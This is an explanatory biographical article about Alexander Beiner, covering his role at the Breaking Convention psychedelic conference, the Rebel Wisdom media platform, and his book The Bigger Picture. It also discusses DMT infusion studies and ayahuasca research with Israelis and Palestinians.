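# Alexander Beiner: from psychedelic conferences to Rebel Wisdom, Substack and writing on AI

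## Who is Alexander Beiner, and how did he enter the psychedelic field?

Alexander Beiner is a London-based writer, facilitator and film-maker, and an executive director of Breaking Convention, a British conference on psychedelic drugs. He also co-founded the media platform Rebel Wisdom, wrote the book *The Bigger Picture* (2023) and runs the Substack publication Kainos. He speaks and writes about AI as a cultural commentator, not a researcher, for an audience that knows him from psychedelics and cultural criticism. At the 2023 conference, he gave a talk on how the drug DMT might help people make sense of AI and the internet (Breaking Convention, 2023).

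Three terms used in Beiner's circles need explaining. *Sensemaking* means working out, alone or with others, what is going on in a confusing situation well enough to act. People around Beiner also use the word for media and group practices meant to help with this, and his biography on the Psychedelic Society's *Alexander Beiner* page connects Rebel Wisdom with "cultural sensemaking". The *metacrisis* is the idea that ecological, political, technological and psychological crises share underlying causes, so nobody can solve them one by one. The *psychedelic renaissance* is the return of scientific and public interest in psychedelic drugs, which many people date from the 2000s. Beiner credits it to Rick Strassman, an American psychiatrist who gave DMT to volunteers in the 1990s, though he mentions a 2006 study at Johns Hopkins University as the usual starting point.

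### From an internet forum to a marketing job

Beiner gave the fullest account of his early career in a November 2025 podcast interview, Psychedelics Today's *Alexander Beiner* (2025). He was recalling events from up to twenty years earlier and corrected himself on dates, so the order of events is more reliable than the years.

Beiner traces his interest to psychedelic experiences at 18 or 19, in about 2005. They left him asking, as the American writer Terence McKenna used to, why everyone wasn't talking about this. He found little to read on the subject, and names McKenna, the psychologist Timothy Leary, and the chemist Alexander Shulgin and his wife Ann as the writers he could find. He says the first book on psychedelics he read was Carlos Castaneda's *Don Juan*. In another interview, Conscious Life's *Exploring Psychedelics*, he says that, in short, he began out of curiosity and because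 of the spiritual and psychological help he felt he had received.

Beiner found people to talk to on the Grow Report, an internet forum that had begun with cannabis and grown to include a network of podcasts. He spent a lot of time there, and once argued about philosophy with the same person for months. One of the network's podcasters, who went by the name Max Freakout, became a friend and introduced him to the thinking around psychedelics. Beiner then started his own show on the network, the Visionary Artists Podcast, in which he interviewed makers of visionary art, which tries to depict altered states of consciousness. Joe Moore, who interviewed Beiner for Psychedelics Today, had used the same forum. Both men consider it a radical influence on the psychedelic scene of the early 2000s, though as former members they may be partial.

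While psychedelic research was at a standstill, Beiner says, people interested in the drugs kept asking whether they could have a social effect beyond the experiences of the individuals who took them. He has kept asking that question since. This helps explain why, although he is the director of a psychedelics conference, he says only about a tenth of his writing is about psychedelics. He is more interested in what a psychedelic approach to areas such as education or institutions would look like.

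Beiner had grown up in Germany and was at university in Dublin for part of this time. He wrote his dissertation there on the science-fiction writer Philip K. Dick, and in his final year he wrote a psychedelic novel, *Beyond the Basin*, which he published himself. He planned to become a novelist and never need a job.

The plan failed. He moved to London in 2009, just after the financial crash, and took a marketing job because it was available. Many members of the forum lived in the city, so he already had contacts in its psychedelic scene. He says he was good at marketing but hated it. He stayed in it for seven or eight years while writing novels. Towards the end he worked for agencies that stage live events for brands, which he quite enjoyed. His old biography on Rebel Wisdom's site describes these employers as "some of the world's top events and marketing agencies", without naming them.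 He eventually stopped writing novels because he was getting nowhere with them, but in 2025 he was working on fiction again.

According to his biographical notes, Beiner co-founded Open Meditation, a school that taught mindfulness without religion, in 2012. The interview account barely covers this work. Breaking Convention's conference programme, *4th International Conference on Psychedelic Consciousness* (2017), describes the school as a social enterprise that specialised in combining meditation with "structured, ceremonial and legal psychedelic experiences". Its model for this was called TTI (Trip, Train, Integrate). The idea was that meditation techniques could help people navigate a psychedelic experience and make use of it afterwards. Beiner taught a workshop on the method at that year's conference. The programme does not report how many people the school taught or how well the method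 worked.

### What Breaking Convention is

Breaking Convention, the conference where he gave that workshop, is named after the United Nations Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, the 1961 treaty on which much drug prohibition rests, according to the drug policy magazine Filter. Its organisers first held it in Canterbury on 1–3 April 2011, with panels run partly by anthropologists from the local university. The University of Kent's *Breaking Convention* (2011), a notice published a month later, put attendance at over 500. *Essays on Psychedelic Consciousness* (2013), the conference's volume of papers, gives 600 delegates from 30 countries and over 80 speakers. The lower attendance figure is better supported, because the conference's current home page also gives 500, and Filter's reporter, who counted more than 1,000 people in 2023, called that twice the 2011 attendance.

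A full conference normally takes place every two years and lasts three days. In 2013 it moved to the University of Greenwich in London. That year David Luke, a Greenwich psychologist and one of the organisers, called it "the world's biggest psychedelic conference", according to Times Higher Education's *Purple corduroy haze* (2013). The organisers now call it Europe's largest. It stayed at Greenwich until 2019, skipped one edition during the pandemic and resumed in 2023 at the University of Exeter.

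The programme is deliberately broad. In 2023, clinical researchers spoke about psilocybin for depression, philosophers discussed whether psychedelic therapy needs metaphysics, a session covered the ethics of borrowing from indigenous traditions, and a panel debated whether the psychedelic bubble had burst. The organisers also put on films, workshops, art and an after-party. Beiner chaired a Saturday session that covered topics ranging from underground therapy to a venture capitalist's ideas on financing the field.

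Despite its size, the event relies mostly on volunteers, including its directors, and a charity supports it. In 2017 ticket sales covered about 95 per cent of the cost. Sponsors have included the Beckley Foundation, a British research and drug-policy organisation, and MAPS, the American non-profit that has led the effort to turn MDMA into a prescription medicine.

The seventh conference took place in Exeter on 17–19 April 2025. In *First Psychedelics graduates celebrate at Europe’s largest conference in Exeter*, the University of Exeter, which hosted the event, announced more than 200 speakers and celebrated the first graduates of its psychedelics programme. In *Dispatch from Breaking Convention 2025*, Bliss (2025) picked out themes including ketamine's path into public healthcare and overlooked risks in the underground scene. In Dreamflesh's *Breaking Convention 2025* (2025), a reviewer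 who had attended all seven meetings described being overwhelmed by how far the event had come from its "relatively humble" beginnings.

Breaking Convention holds smaller events between its full conferences. It advertised a one-day meeting called "Here & Now" at Conway Hall in London for 20 April 2024. It planned another one-day event with the talks company Seed Talks for 16 May 2026, at Woolwich Works in London and online. The next three-day conference is due in Exeter on 15–17 April 2027, according to its home page.

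### Founder, director or organiser?

Sources describe Beiner's role in the Breaking Convention conference differently. Psychedelics Today introduces him as a co-founder. The conference's own biographical page, *Alexander Beiner*, lists him as "Co-Executive Director", and the older Rebel Wisdom biography describes him as one of the organisers.

The 2023 conference programme opens with a note from the directors thanking five founders, who came together at the University of Kent in 2011: Anna Waldstein, Ben Sessa, Cameron Adams, David King and David Luke. Beiner is one of the four directors giving thanks, with Aimee Tollan, Hattie Wells and Nikki Wyrd, and is not named as a founder.

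Beiner helped to manage sponsorship for Breaking Convention in 2015, when the directors were Tollan and four of the founders, according to the programme for the *3rd International Conference on Psychedelic Consciousness* (2015). He had the same job in the 2017 programme, which lists six directors. The host of The Jim Rutt Show introduced him as one of the directors in an interview from his Rebel Wisdom years (*Transcript of Currents 039*), so he was promoted sometime between mid-2017 and 2022.

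"Organiser" and "executive director" of Breaking Convention are both correct, for different years, but "co-founder" is a mistake. It may come from confusion with Rebel Wisdom, which Beiner did co-found. In the Psychedelics Today interview, he doesn't claim to have co-founded Breaking Convention and says only that it is where he is most active in the psychedelic field.

### "Journalist" and "editor"

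The label "journalist" is harder to judge. The conference, the Psychedelic Society and the OPEN Foundation (a Dutch non-profit for psychedelic research) all use it. Beiner applied it to himself in the Conscious Life interview, as someone who likes to pick things apart. But it seems to be a fairly late addition, since the 2017 programme listed him as a "writer, psychedelic theorist" and Rebel Wisdom's site as a "facilitator, writer and theorist".

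Beiner describes himself first as a writer, which is a safer description than "journalist". His podcasts and later media work clearly make him a journalist in the broad sense of someone who interviews people and publishes the results, but there is little evidence that he trained in a newsroom or worked regularly for the press. His account of the years before 2017 includes nothing resembling a newsroom job. The only established newspaper in his biographies is the Guardian, for which he had reportedly written about psychedelics by mid-2017, but they give no title or date for the work.

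There is even less evidence for "editor". Breaking Convention's *Neurotransmissions* (2013) page, for a collection of 23 essays from the conference, lists King, Adams, Luke, Sessa and Tollan as editors and Beiner as a contributor. His closest role to editor was at Rebel Wisdom, where he led on written content. There is better evidence for "facilitator", including the meditation workshops and the live events he went on to run. He says he also trained as a counsellor.

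The conference's page dates *Neurotransmissions* to 2013, while different biographies of Beiner give 2014 and 2016. The publisher's date of 3 July 2015, given in Penguin Random House's *Neurotransmissions* (2015), is almost certainly correct, because delegates at the conference of 10–12 July that year found it in their welcome packs as the organisers' latest book.

Beiner's essay in it is called "The Psychedelic Shadow", as was a talk he gave at the 2015 conference. "Shadow" is the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the parts of the personality that a person will not acknowledge. In his abstract for the talk, Beiner wrote that eastern contemplative traditions encourage people who take psychedelics to think of the ego as something to get beyond. He suspected that this made the ego itself into a shadow that the community preferred not to look at. He argued that trying to transcend the ego without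 first integrating the shadow was a fallacy. He made this criticism of his own community at its main conference, drawing on his experience of teaching meditation.

Two years later, Beiner took on a wider subject in his 2017 talk, "The Role of Psychedelics in a Post-Truth World". He covered the history of progressive culture since the 1960s and asked what cultural role psychedelics could play after Donald Trump's election and the Brexit vote. He drew on integral theory, associated with the American writer Ken Wilber, which arranges psychological and spiritual development in stages. He asked whether psychedelics could reliably move people from one stage to the next and, if so, whether they could still change the world. The abstract leaves both questions open and says the talk will also examine the strengths and weaknesses of his own TTI model.

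By then his time in marketing was nearly over. The conference's press officer in 2015 had been a David Fuller, very probably the former Channel 4 News journalist of that name. Beiner set up Rebel Wisdom with the journalist before leaving his agency job.

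## What was Rebel Wisdom, and what did Beiner do there?

Rebel Wisdom was an online media platform that published long interviews and documentaries and ran courses, retreats and public events. Beiner and David Fuller founded it in London in 2017 and closed it in 2022. Second Renaissance's *Rebel Wisdom*, a short directory profile, also lists Ivo Mensch, but the platform's own site presents only Beiner and Fuller as founders.

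Fuller worked for Channel 4 News, a leading British television news programme, for ten years. From 2011 he made documentaries for the BBC and Channel 4, mostly for the foreign-affairs series *Unreported World*. According to his Rebel Wisdom biography, he was the first mainstream television journalist to cover the revival of psychedelic science, in 2008. That claim is hard to check, but it suggests that he and Beiner shared an interest in psychedelics long before they worked together.

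In notes to his later podcast, collected in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast The Kainos Podcast*, Beiner says the growing split between established and alternative media has been a big focus of his work since 2016, the year of the Brexit vote and Trump's election. He also describes himself as having been "woke critical" since then.

The founders believed they were living through "a civilisational-level crisis of ideas", in which an "old operating system" was breaking down and a new one was struggling to emerge. They argued that people could no longer trust traditional media to make sense of the world, and that longer, more open conversations online were filling the gap. As a new outlet, Rebel Wisdom stood to gain from this distrust, though Fuller at least had worked in traditional media.

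An earlier version of the site credited the founding to Fuller alone, though it listed Beiner further down as "Co-Founder". The later version, whose text is otherwise much the same, credits both men equally. The earlier wording fits the platform's first films, which were Fuller's.

### The films and their audience

The first Rebel Wisdom interview was with Jordan Peterson, according to The Unspeakable, a podcast by the American writer Meghan Daum. Peterson is a Canadian psychologist who had become famous for attacking political correctness. Fuller later made *Truth in the Time of Chaos*, which he calls the first full documentary about Peterson. In a January 2018 notice titled *Grappling with Jordan Peterson*, the magazine Wild Culture called it one of the best films on Peterson it had seen.

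The timing was very good, because Cathy Newman of Channel 4 News had just interviewed Peterson and the bad-tempered exchange had gone viral. In *A Glitch in the Matrix* (2018), his introduction to a second film, Fuller explained that he knew both sides and had tried to mediate between them afterwards. In the film, he used the interview to examine what he saw as the ideological blind spots of the mainstream media. UnHerd, a British opinion site, reported that Channel 4 froze him out for making a documentary about Peterson's ideas.

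Peterson belonged to what people were starting to call the Intellectual Dark Web, a loose group of commentators who said they were having difficult conversations that the mainstream media avoided. Rebel Wisdom interviewed several of them, including the evolutionary biologists Bret Weinstein and Heather Heying, who had left Evergreen State College in Washington State after a dispute with student activists.

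Over time the platform gave more room to people with general theories of what had gone wrong. Iain McGilchrist, a psychiatrist, argues that Western culture has let the analytical left side of the brain dominate the more holistic right. John Vervaeke, a cognitive scientist in Toronto, had made a popular lecture series on the "meaning crisis", and in 2022 Rebel Wisdom was making a documentary about his ideas. Daniel Schmachtenberger, whose main interest is how to design a civilisation that can survive its own technology, gave the platform one of its defining interviews. In Rebel Wisdom's *Daniel Schmachtenberger* (2019), the audio version of the film "The War on Sensemaking", he asked why the "information ecology" was so damaged and what would make it healthy. He argued that people need to be able to work out what is true before they can begin to act well.

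Penguin New Zealand's author page for Beiner lists "a quarter of a million subscribers" for Rebel Wisdom. It does not break the figure down by platform, so the same person may be counted more than once. In the Psychedelics Today interview, Beiner mentions only a "fairly sizable audience" on YouTube, Substack and a few other places. The podcast feed alone reached 214 episodes, according to Winamp's *Rebel Wisdom* page, which reproduces the platform's programme notes.

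### What Beiner did

Fuller was the main interviewer, and Beiner ran the live events and courses. The programme notes support this, at least for the end of the period. They list Fuller as a participant in eight of about two dozen episodes between late March and late September 2022, and Beiner in none. Both men led "New Masculinity" weekends early on and hosted the main online course.

Beiner also wrote articles and made films. One film, about half an hour long, covered psychedelic capitalism: how investors and drug companies have moved into psychedelics, and how their incentives affect the way people use the drugs. He returned to the subject at greater length in his book.

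His events drew on what he had taught at Open Meditation. The first Rebel Wisdom Summit took place in London on 12 May, almost certainly in 2019, with McGilchrist, Weinstein, Heying and the futurist Jordan Greenhall as speakers. The organisers capped attendance at 150, and tickets sold out within a few weeks. After the talks, the audience discussed them in small facilitated groups, using mindfulness, self-inquiry and active listening. The aim was to bring everyone into "flow", which Rebel Wisdom's account of the Summit describes as a neurological state in which new ideas come "in a cascade from our unconscious minds". This was an ambitious aim for a day of talks and group discussion, and the organisers offered no evidence that they achieved it.

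### Sensemaking in practice

The best example of Beiner's own approach is a course he designed, "Hidden Ways of Knowing". He had spent several years learning from people in the "sensemaking space", and wanted to bring in theories and practices he thought the conversation left out. In Tune In To Leadership's *Rebel Wisdom Course* (2021), Greg Thomas, a jazz musician who taught on the course, called it "Sensemaking From the Edge" and gave its starting date as 11 September 2021.

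The course was a weekend retreat over video, followed by four weekly practice sessions. People could join alone for £395, or as a group of four, together in a house or rented flat, for £900. Those who joined alone worked in "pods" with three others. For parts of the weekend, everyone left their screens and went outside.

On the first day, Thomas taught "navigating culture" with Pamela von Sabljar, a facilitator. He presented the blues as a wisdom tradition and used it to talk about race and identity. The second day was about complexity. Nora Bateson, a systems theorist, taught Warm Data, a technique for noticing how the meaning of information changes with context. Tyson Yunkaporta, an Aboriginal academic, introduced memory techniques, including one in which people store information in an object they make by hand. In the weekly sessions, von Sabljar led "emergent dialogue", in which a group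 pays attention to patterns that appear in its conversation. Beiner joined her for the first and last sessions.

Very little of this looks like checking facts. On its course page, Rebel Wisdom argues, drawing partly on Bateson, that societies and families are more like organisms than engines, so nobody can understand them from a diagram and people have to practise seeing them from several perspectives. That is a reasonable case for humility about complex systems, but it gives no obvious way to tell a good perspective from a bad one.

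The flagship course, "Sensemaking 101", came closer to ordinary critical thinking. It lasted eight weeks, according to Other Life, a podcast on which Fuller promoted it, and Schmachtenberger and Vervaeke were among the guest teachers. It started with mindfulness and discernment, then applied them to culture, systems and the media. In its list of courses, Rebel Wisdom said that by early 2022 the course had more than 1,000 alumni, who rated it nine out of ten on average. That rating shows how much they liked the course, but not whether it made them better at judging what to believe.

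In June 2022 Beiner curated a five-week course called "Embodiment and Flow". Vervaeke opened it by explaining the theory that thinking takes place in the body and its surroundings as well as in the brain. Later sessions covered breathing, bodywork and drumming. In the fourth week, participants discussed a piece of current media while paying attention to their physical and emotional reactions. Rebel Wisdom wrote on the course page that, after years of films and courses, the team had come to think that making sense of things had to start with the body. Since about 2018, Beiner had also been developing his own practice along these lines, a "Sovereignty Meditation" that combines breathwork, concentration, contemplation and journaling.

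### Did Rebel Wisdom cover AI?

Rebel Wisdom covered the dangers of technology, though not much in its last months. The clearest example is "In Search of the Third Attractor", a two-part interview with Schmachtenberger released in August 2022. He argued that increasingly powerful technology gives people more capacity to destroy as well as to create. He thought this would probably lead either to chaotic breakdown or to an authoritarian system of control built to prevent it. The "third attractor" is an outcome that avoids both.

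The first part runs for two and three-quarter hours, and less than ten minutes of it is about AI, one of several dangerous technologies in the running order. The AI segment comes between one on biotechnology and a much longer one on "multipolar traps", in which competition pushes each party to do something harmful because it would lose out to its rivals if it refused. Beiner later took up a similar idea under the name Moloch.

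Otherwise, Rebel Wisdom's concerns about technology in 2022 were mostly about social media. Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, discussed how platforms distort the work of the people who post on them. Jim Rutt, a former head of the Santa Fe Institute, debated Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter with the philosopher Aaron Rabinowitz. The writers Paul Kingsnorth and Mary Harrington objected more broadly to the modern wish to transcend the limits of nature. The programme notes for these episodes do not mention Beiner. Rebel Wisdom was ending when ChatGPT came out that November, so it missed the period when AI became an everyday subject.

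### Critics, and the founders' replies

Rebel Wisdom faced its hardest test in 2021, when Bret Weinstein, who had spoken at its first Summit, used his *DarkHorse* podcast to question Covid vaccines and promote the antiparasitic drug ivermectin. Large trials later found that ivermectin had no meaningful benefit against Covid. Critics of Weinstein's claims included the podcaster Sam Harris and Yuri Deigin, another former guest.

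Fuller responded with a series of films. In Rebel Wisdom's *Eric Weinstein Vaccines Ivermectin Dark Horse*, he interviewed Weinstein's brother Eric about the dispute. Eruditorum Press' *IDSG Ep92 The Better Skeptics Project, with Jeff Eaton and Kristin Rawls*, a podcast episode about a related project, lists this and five other Rebel Wisdom films as references. One gave the case for and against ivermectin, and another was an investigation of Weinstein's podcast. Fuller also wrote an article that August on the controversy and alternative media, and discussed the responsibilities of independent outlets in an interview, according to Chartable's *David Fuller*.

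A film with speakers for and against can make a weak medical claim look stronger than it is. But Fuller was investigating someone his own audience admired, and few outlets that depend on subscribers are keen to do that.

Rebel Wisdom also drew more general criticism for its guests. The anthropologist Chris Kavanagh co-hosts *Decoding the Gurus*, a podcast that analyses public intellectuals as "secular gurus", including some whom Rebel Wisdom had featured. Fuller invited him on in March 2022, challenged him with other people's objections to his podcast, and published a long written analysis alongside the film. The writer Daniel Pinchbeck, by contrast, complained that Rebel Wisdom didn't take conspiracy theories seriously enough. Rebel Wisdom interviewed him too, and published an accompanying article on the subject.

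Many people had also noticed that the guests were mostly men. Rebel Wisdom acknowledged this in the notes to a September 2022 episode and said its team had regularly asked itself why. In response, it hosted a conversation with two women, Schuyler Brown and Samantha Sweetwater, about whether it was failing to hear a more "feminine" contribution. That seems an odd way to answer the complaint, since women could have come on to talk about anything the men did.

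### Why it closed

By 2022 Fuller had lost faith in much of the scene that had made Rebel Wisdom popular. That July he wrote a long post called "What Happened to Jordan Peterson?". Peterson had started posting angry monologues about the culture wars, and Fuller told UnHerd that "the current incarnation of Peterson is unrecognisable" to him. Fuller was also increasingly uneasy about other members of the Intellectual Dark Web.

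Fuller later discussed the decision to close in Other Life's *How the Intellectual Dark Web Ended with David Fuller*. He argued that "heterodoxy", or challenging mainstream opinion, had exhausted itself once "wokeness" had peaked. He also talked about how Covid affected public intellectual life and about audience capture, where people who post online drift towards whatever their followers reward. This suggests that he closed the platform because he no longer believed in the movement around it, though money or tiredness may have played a part.

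Beiner has said less about the end of Rebel Wisdom. He told Psychedelics Today that it ran for about five years and then ended, but didn't explain why. A year after leaving, he described the change as "intense, scary and exciting". Rebel Wisdom had planned a London festival called the Last Campfire for 5 November 2022, with Schmachtenberger among the speakers. Beiner says he started his own Substack the same day, and he already had a book due out the following year.

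## What does "The Bigger Picture" argue?

In *The Bigger Picture*, Beiner asks whether psychedelics can help societies with their largest problems, as well as individuals with depression or trauma. Hay House, best known for self-help and spirituality, published the book on 13 June 2023. Beiner had previewed it that January in a talk at Exeter. The talk's abstract, in the Philosophy and Psychedelics Exeter Research Group's *Strange Drugs for Strange Times*, describes the problem as "the Big Crisis", a set of overlapping existential risks close to what others in his circle call the metacrisis.

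The argument starts from the complexity of these problems, which makes them hard to solve. As Beiner explained to Psychedelics Today in 2025, complexity for him means that the problems change while people are trying to fix them. For example, widening a road to relieve congestion may attract more drivers. Beiner compares planning a solution to drawing a map on wet sand while the water keeps washing it away. He therefore distrusts grand plans and prefers to try something, see what happens and adjust.

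He thinks people are bad at this because they get stuck in fixed ways of seeing. Following Vervaeke, he argues that all intelligence involves bias, because nobody can attend to everything and the mind selects what seems relevant, sometimes badly. Psychedelics may loosen that selection. In Psychedelics Today's *PT456* (2023), he defined psychedelic thinking as flexibility, with "a looseness and a creativity and a playfulness" in how people approach the world.

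His clearest explanation of how this could help comes from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, Nora Bateson's father. In a "double bind", a person faces two conflicting demands and can't walk away from either. For example, a mother asks her child for a hug, then pulls back when the child comes, so the child is wrong whether they hug her or refuse. Bateson proposed this in the 1950s as an explanation of schizophrenia, which psychiatrists no longer accept, but Beiner is interested in how a person gets out of the bind. Someone who sees more of the context, such as the mother's own fear of closeness, has more ways to respond. Beiner thinks psychedelics can supply that context to individuals, and potentially to cultures. The claim about cultures is much harder to defend, because a culture has no single mind that could take the drug and see its situation afresh.

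### The DMT experiments at Imperial

Beiner tells much of the story through his own part in research on extended-state DMT at Imperial College London. DMT normally wears off in less than 20 minutes when people smoke or inject it. In *A Model for the Application of Target-Controlled Intravenous Infusion*, Gallimore and Strassman (2016) proposed prolonging the effects with a drip that keeps a steady level of the drug in the body, a method anaesthetists use.

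The Imperial team tested a simpler version, with a fixed drip rate. For *Psychological and physiological effects of extended DMT*, Luan, Eckernäs and colleagues (2023) recruited eleven healthy volunteers who had taken psychedelics before. Each session began with a 30-second injection to bring on the effects quickly, followed by a slow infusion, for a total of 30 minutes. The researchers tried four doses, from about 24 mg in total to about 73 mg, and a placebo, with at least two weeks between sessions. Volunteers lay in a decorated hospital room wearing eye masks and listening to ambient music. A recorded prompt asked them to rate the intensity of the experience from 0 to 10 every couple of minutes, and they rated their anxiety less often. The team also recorded brain activity and heart rate, and took blood samples.

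The method worked. Effects peaked after about two minutes, stayed slightly below the peak for the rest of the infusion and had almost disappeared 20 minutes after it stopped. Anxiety stayed low on average. Heart rate rose sharply, by about 35 beats a minute even at the lowest dose, but came down while the experience continued. Blood levels of DMT kept rising after the first ten minutes, but the experience didn't get stronger, so the volunteers may have been developing short-term tolerance.

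One volunteer became anxious, felt discomfort in the chest and asked to stop after 26 minutes, though doctors found nothing wrong. The study was also small, doses were mostly given in rising order, and several volunteers missed some of them. Its reassuring results on anxiety may not hold at higher doses. *Acute dose-dependent effects and self-guided titration of continuous N,N-dimethyltryptamine infusions*, a study of 22 people on two-hour infusions, found that its fastest rate caused significant anxiety. That rate was higher than any Imperial used.

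Luan and colleagues do not name their volunteers. Beiner has said he helped to test doses and pump speeds. In Conscious Life's *Unraveling the Mysteries of DMT*, he told Chris Timmermann, one of Luan's co-authors, that he had taken part in one of Timmermann's extended-DMT studies. Adventures Through The Mind's *How Psychedelics Can Help Us Make Sense Of The Meta-Crisis* introduces him as one of the first people to experience extended-state DMT. That description is fair if it refers to the new method, but Luan and colleagues mention an earlier study with infusions of up to 90 minutes.

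His own account is much stranger than the paper. He describes a place like outer space, with entities as big as planets and a huge "Spider Queen" who taught him about intimacy. He told DoubleBlind, in *There's Now A Way To Stay In DMT Space Longer*, that a "teaching presence" made him face personal problems he had been avoiding and told him he would have to deal with his relationship issues before he could see aliens. He used curiosity and meditation techniques to keep his balance, according to *Actually breaking through to the other side*, a report on a panel of volunteers.

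He concluded from this that personal and metaphysical questions belong together. He had made a similar point in "The Psychedelic Shadow", and it puts him at odds with McKenna, who thought people should get past their personal material on the way to hyperspace. He also told DoubleBlind that the entities "seem to be ontologically real", meaning that they exist outside the person who meets them. The Imperial study doesn't support that. Its volunteers reported meeting entities, more often towards the end of the infusion at the two higher doses, but the researchers were measuring experiences, not whether the entities existed. Timmermann has warned that DMT makes what people see feel authentic.

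### Moloch and the market

Beiner worries that even if psychedelics can change how people think, the market will change psychedelics first. He calls this danger Moloch. He describes Moloch as a Canaanite god to whom people sacrificed what mattered most to them, often their children, in return for victory or wealth. The modern use comes from Scott Alexander's 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch", which borrows the figure from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* to personify destructive competition of the kind that Schmachtenberger calls a multipolar trap. (The notes to Beiner's 2023 Psychedelics Today interview mistakenly credit the essay to Ginsberg.)

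Suppose two companies are developing psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, as a treatment for depression. Both would like patients to spend many hours with a therapist. Neither can patent a compound that mushrooms already make, but each can try to patent a new way of producing or giving it. The first company seeks patents because its investors want protection before they pay for trials. The second must then do the same or lose its investors. Then the first company cuts the hours of therapy to make its treatment cheaper to deliver, and the second has to match it. Patients end up with less support and other researchers have to work around the patents, although nobody at either company intended this.

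Beiner says this kind of capture has already begun, a concern he explored in his earlier film on psychedelic capitalism. He argues that the market rewards profit and winning, whereas psychedelics should serve truth and human flourishing. He also calls these races to the bottom "zero-sum games", which is slightly misleading because everyone can lose in a race to the bottom, while in a zero-sum game one side gains exactly what the other loses.

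The example also leaves out some benefits of competition. Patents can help pay for expensive trials, and rivals may bring prices down. A regulator could require a minimum amount of therapy, so no company would lose business by providing it.

Beiner's own remedy is for enough people to stop playing the game, though he admits this is difficult for anyone whose income depends on it. The pressure to compete is also a problem for his argument, because if competition makes well-meaning people behave badly, making them more open-minded will not remove that pressure. He could reply that people who see the game clearly are more likely to agree on new rules. But they would still need to reach that agreement and enforce it, and Beiner says much less about how. He later applied the idea of Moloch to AI and built his documentary *Leviathan* around it.

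### Medicine and cognitive liberty

This fear of capture has affected his views on medical use. In 2023 he compared the medicalisation of psychedelics to a Trojan horse, in that it brings in more than it appears to. By the 2025 interview he was "in two minds" about whether psychedelics should become medicines at all, and had moved back towards an argument from *cognitive liberty*, the right to alter your own consciousness as long as you don't hurt anyone else. He attributed the change to seeing the worst of psychedelic capitalism, though he was also impressed by some of what had happened in Australia since it legalised psilocybin for medical use.

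One of Beiner's objections is that once psychedelics are medicines, psychiatrists who have never taken one outrank guides with twenty years' experience. He also says that working-class people in Britain often feel that therapy is not for them, so legal treatment may go mostly to people who already have the money and time and feel welcome. He thinks a state with the power to forbid ways of changing consciousness might go on to prescribe how people should change it.

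Beiner agrees with his interviewer, Joe Moore, that the medical route should be one of several, alongside personal and religious use. He regards psychedelic religion as a human right, but wants new groups to have checks and balances that would stop harmful cults from forming. He suggests a public list, a bit like a wiki, of organisations people can trust.

The case for medical use has strengthened since the book came out. Imperial College London's *Ayahuasca compound has significant and lasting effect on depression*, a 2026 announcement of trial results, says that DMT's antidepressant effects were still present after three months, and after six in some patients. These results do not answer Beiner's objections about access and power. But cognitive liberty would not keep commercial interests out either, since anyone free to take a drug is also a potential customer.

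### Israelis and Palestinians drinking ayahuasca

Beiner's most interesting evidence that psychedelics can affect relations between groups is a study of Israelis and Palestinians who drink ayahuasca together. Ayahuasca is an Amazonian brew that contains DMT and a second ingredient that stops the gut from breaking down the DMT. For *Relational Processes in Ayahuasca Groups of Palestinians and Israelis* (2021), Roseman, Ron and colleagues interviewed 18 Jewish Israelis and 13 Palestinians from five groups. Roseman also observed ceremonies with two groups. People had joined for personal and spiritual growth, and peacebuilding was not the main stated purpose of any ceremony.

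Eighteen of the 31 described moments of unity in which national and religious identities seemed to dissolve. Twenty-one described connecting with the other side through its differences, usually when somebody sang or prayed in Arabic or Hebrew. One Jewish man said that suddenly hearing the language he "most hated" sent him into "love and light".

Fifteen people described a painful revelation about the conflict, though each person had few of them. A former Israeli soldier relived an arrest he had made, this time from inside the family's living room. He was horrified to see himself come through the door in a ski mask, and he later began to study Arabic.

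Beiner stresses the researchers' finding that talk of everyone being one could get in the way of an honest conversation about the conflict. The groups were far from equal. Palestinians usually made up no more than a fifth of participants, the main language was Hebrew and most facilitators were Jewish Israelis. Roseman and Karkabi (2021), in *On Revelations and Revolutions*, drew on the same interviews and argued that the groups' "apolitical" ideal of harmony protected Israeli dominance by suppressing conflict. They describe a Palestinian woman, Ruqaiya, who during a ceremony on Yom Kippur, the Jewish Day of Atonement, had a vision of blood flowing into the land and broke the harmony by angrily singing the opening verses of the Quran. Some Jewish participants rejected her message, but she later led her own ceremonies, which included Palestinian culture and politics.

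This supports Beiner's view that psychedelics help only when people are willing to face what divides them. It is weaker evidence that ayahuasca can make peace, because the interviewees had chosen to join mixed groups and talk about them, most were fairly well off, and no comparison group met and sang without the drug. Beiner also mentions a later project that took Israelis and Palestinians to Spain for ceremonies aimed at resolving conflict, which would be a more direct test.

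### From individuals to institutions

The book's largest claim is that people can carry what they learn from psychedelics into schools, companies and governments. But Beiner told DoubleBlind that it is too simplistic to think personal growth will save the world once enough people have raised their consciousness. Roseman and colleagues found a belief among the people they studied that change "ripples" outwards from individuals, and they are also sceptical of it.

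Beiner instead suggests that people ask which ways of being they have learned from psychedelics and how an institution could adopt them. A rigid organisation might need more humour, for example. Moore remarked that the book has no very specific call to action, and Beiner agreed. He admires the psychologist Jonathan Haidt for giving schools simple rules about phones, but thinks nobody can write similar rules for a whole culture. This fits his view of complex problems but makes his proposal hard to test.

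Some evidence supports the first step, from drug to individual. The editorial *Psychedelic sociality* cites a placebo-controlled trial in which LSD increased empathy while people were under its influence. For the later steps, Beiner mostly has stories. He advises Minds, an organisation that explores psychedelics for problem-solving, and likes to tell how its founder, the scientist Bruce Damer, had an insight about the origin of life while on ayahuasca that led to published research. But Damer's idea spread because other scientists could examine it, and they did not need to become more psychedelic to do so. Beiner also recognises that companies could easily capture this use of the drugs, and jokes about everyone at the consultancy Deloitte taking acid.

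The ayahuasca groups come closest to showing an institution change. Many of the Palestinians who won recognition by singing later became helpers or facilitators, so the groups became somewhat more equal. But these were small communities built around the drug, very different from a government department.

Loosening people's thinking can also make it worse. Beiner warns that the flexibility DMT brings can turn into paranoia, delusion and conspiracy theories. Roseman and colleagues describe psychedelics as "non-specific amplifiers", which intensify whatever is already in a person's mind or surroundings. In a ruthlessly competitive company, they might intensify the competition.

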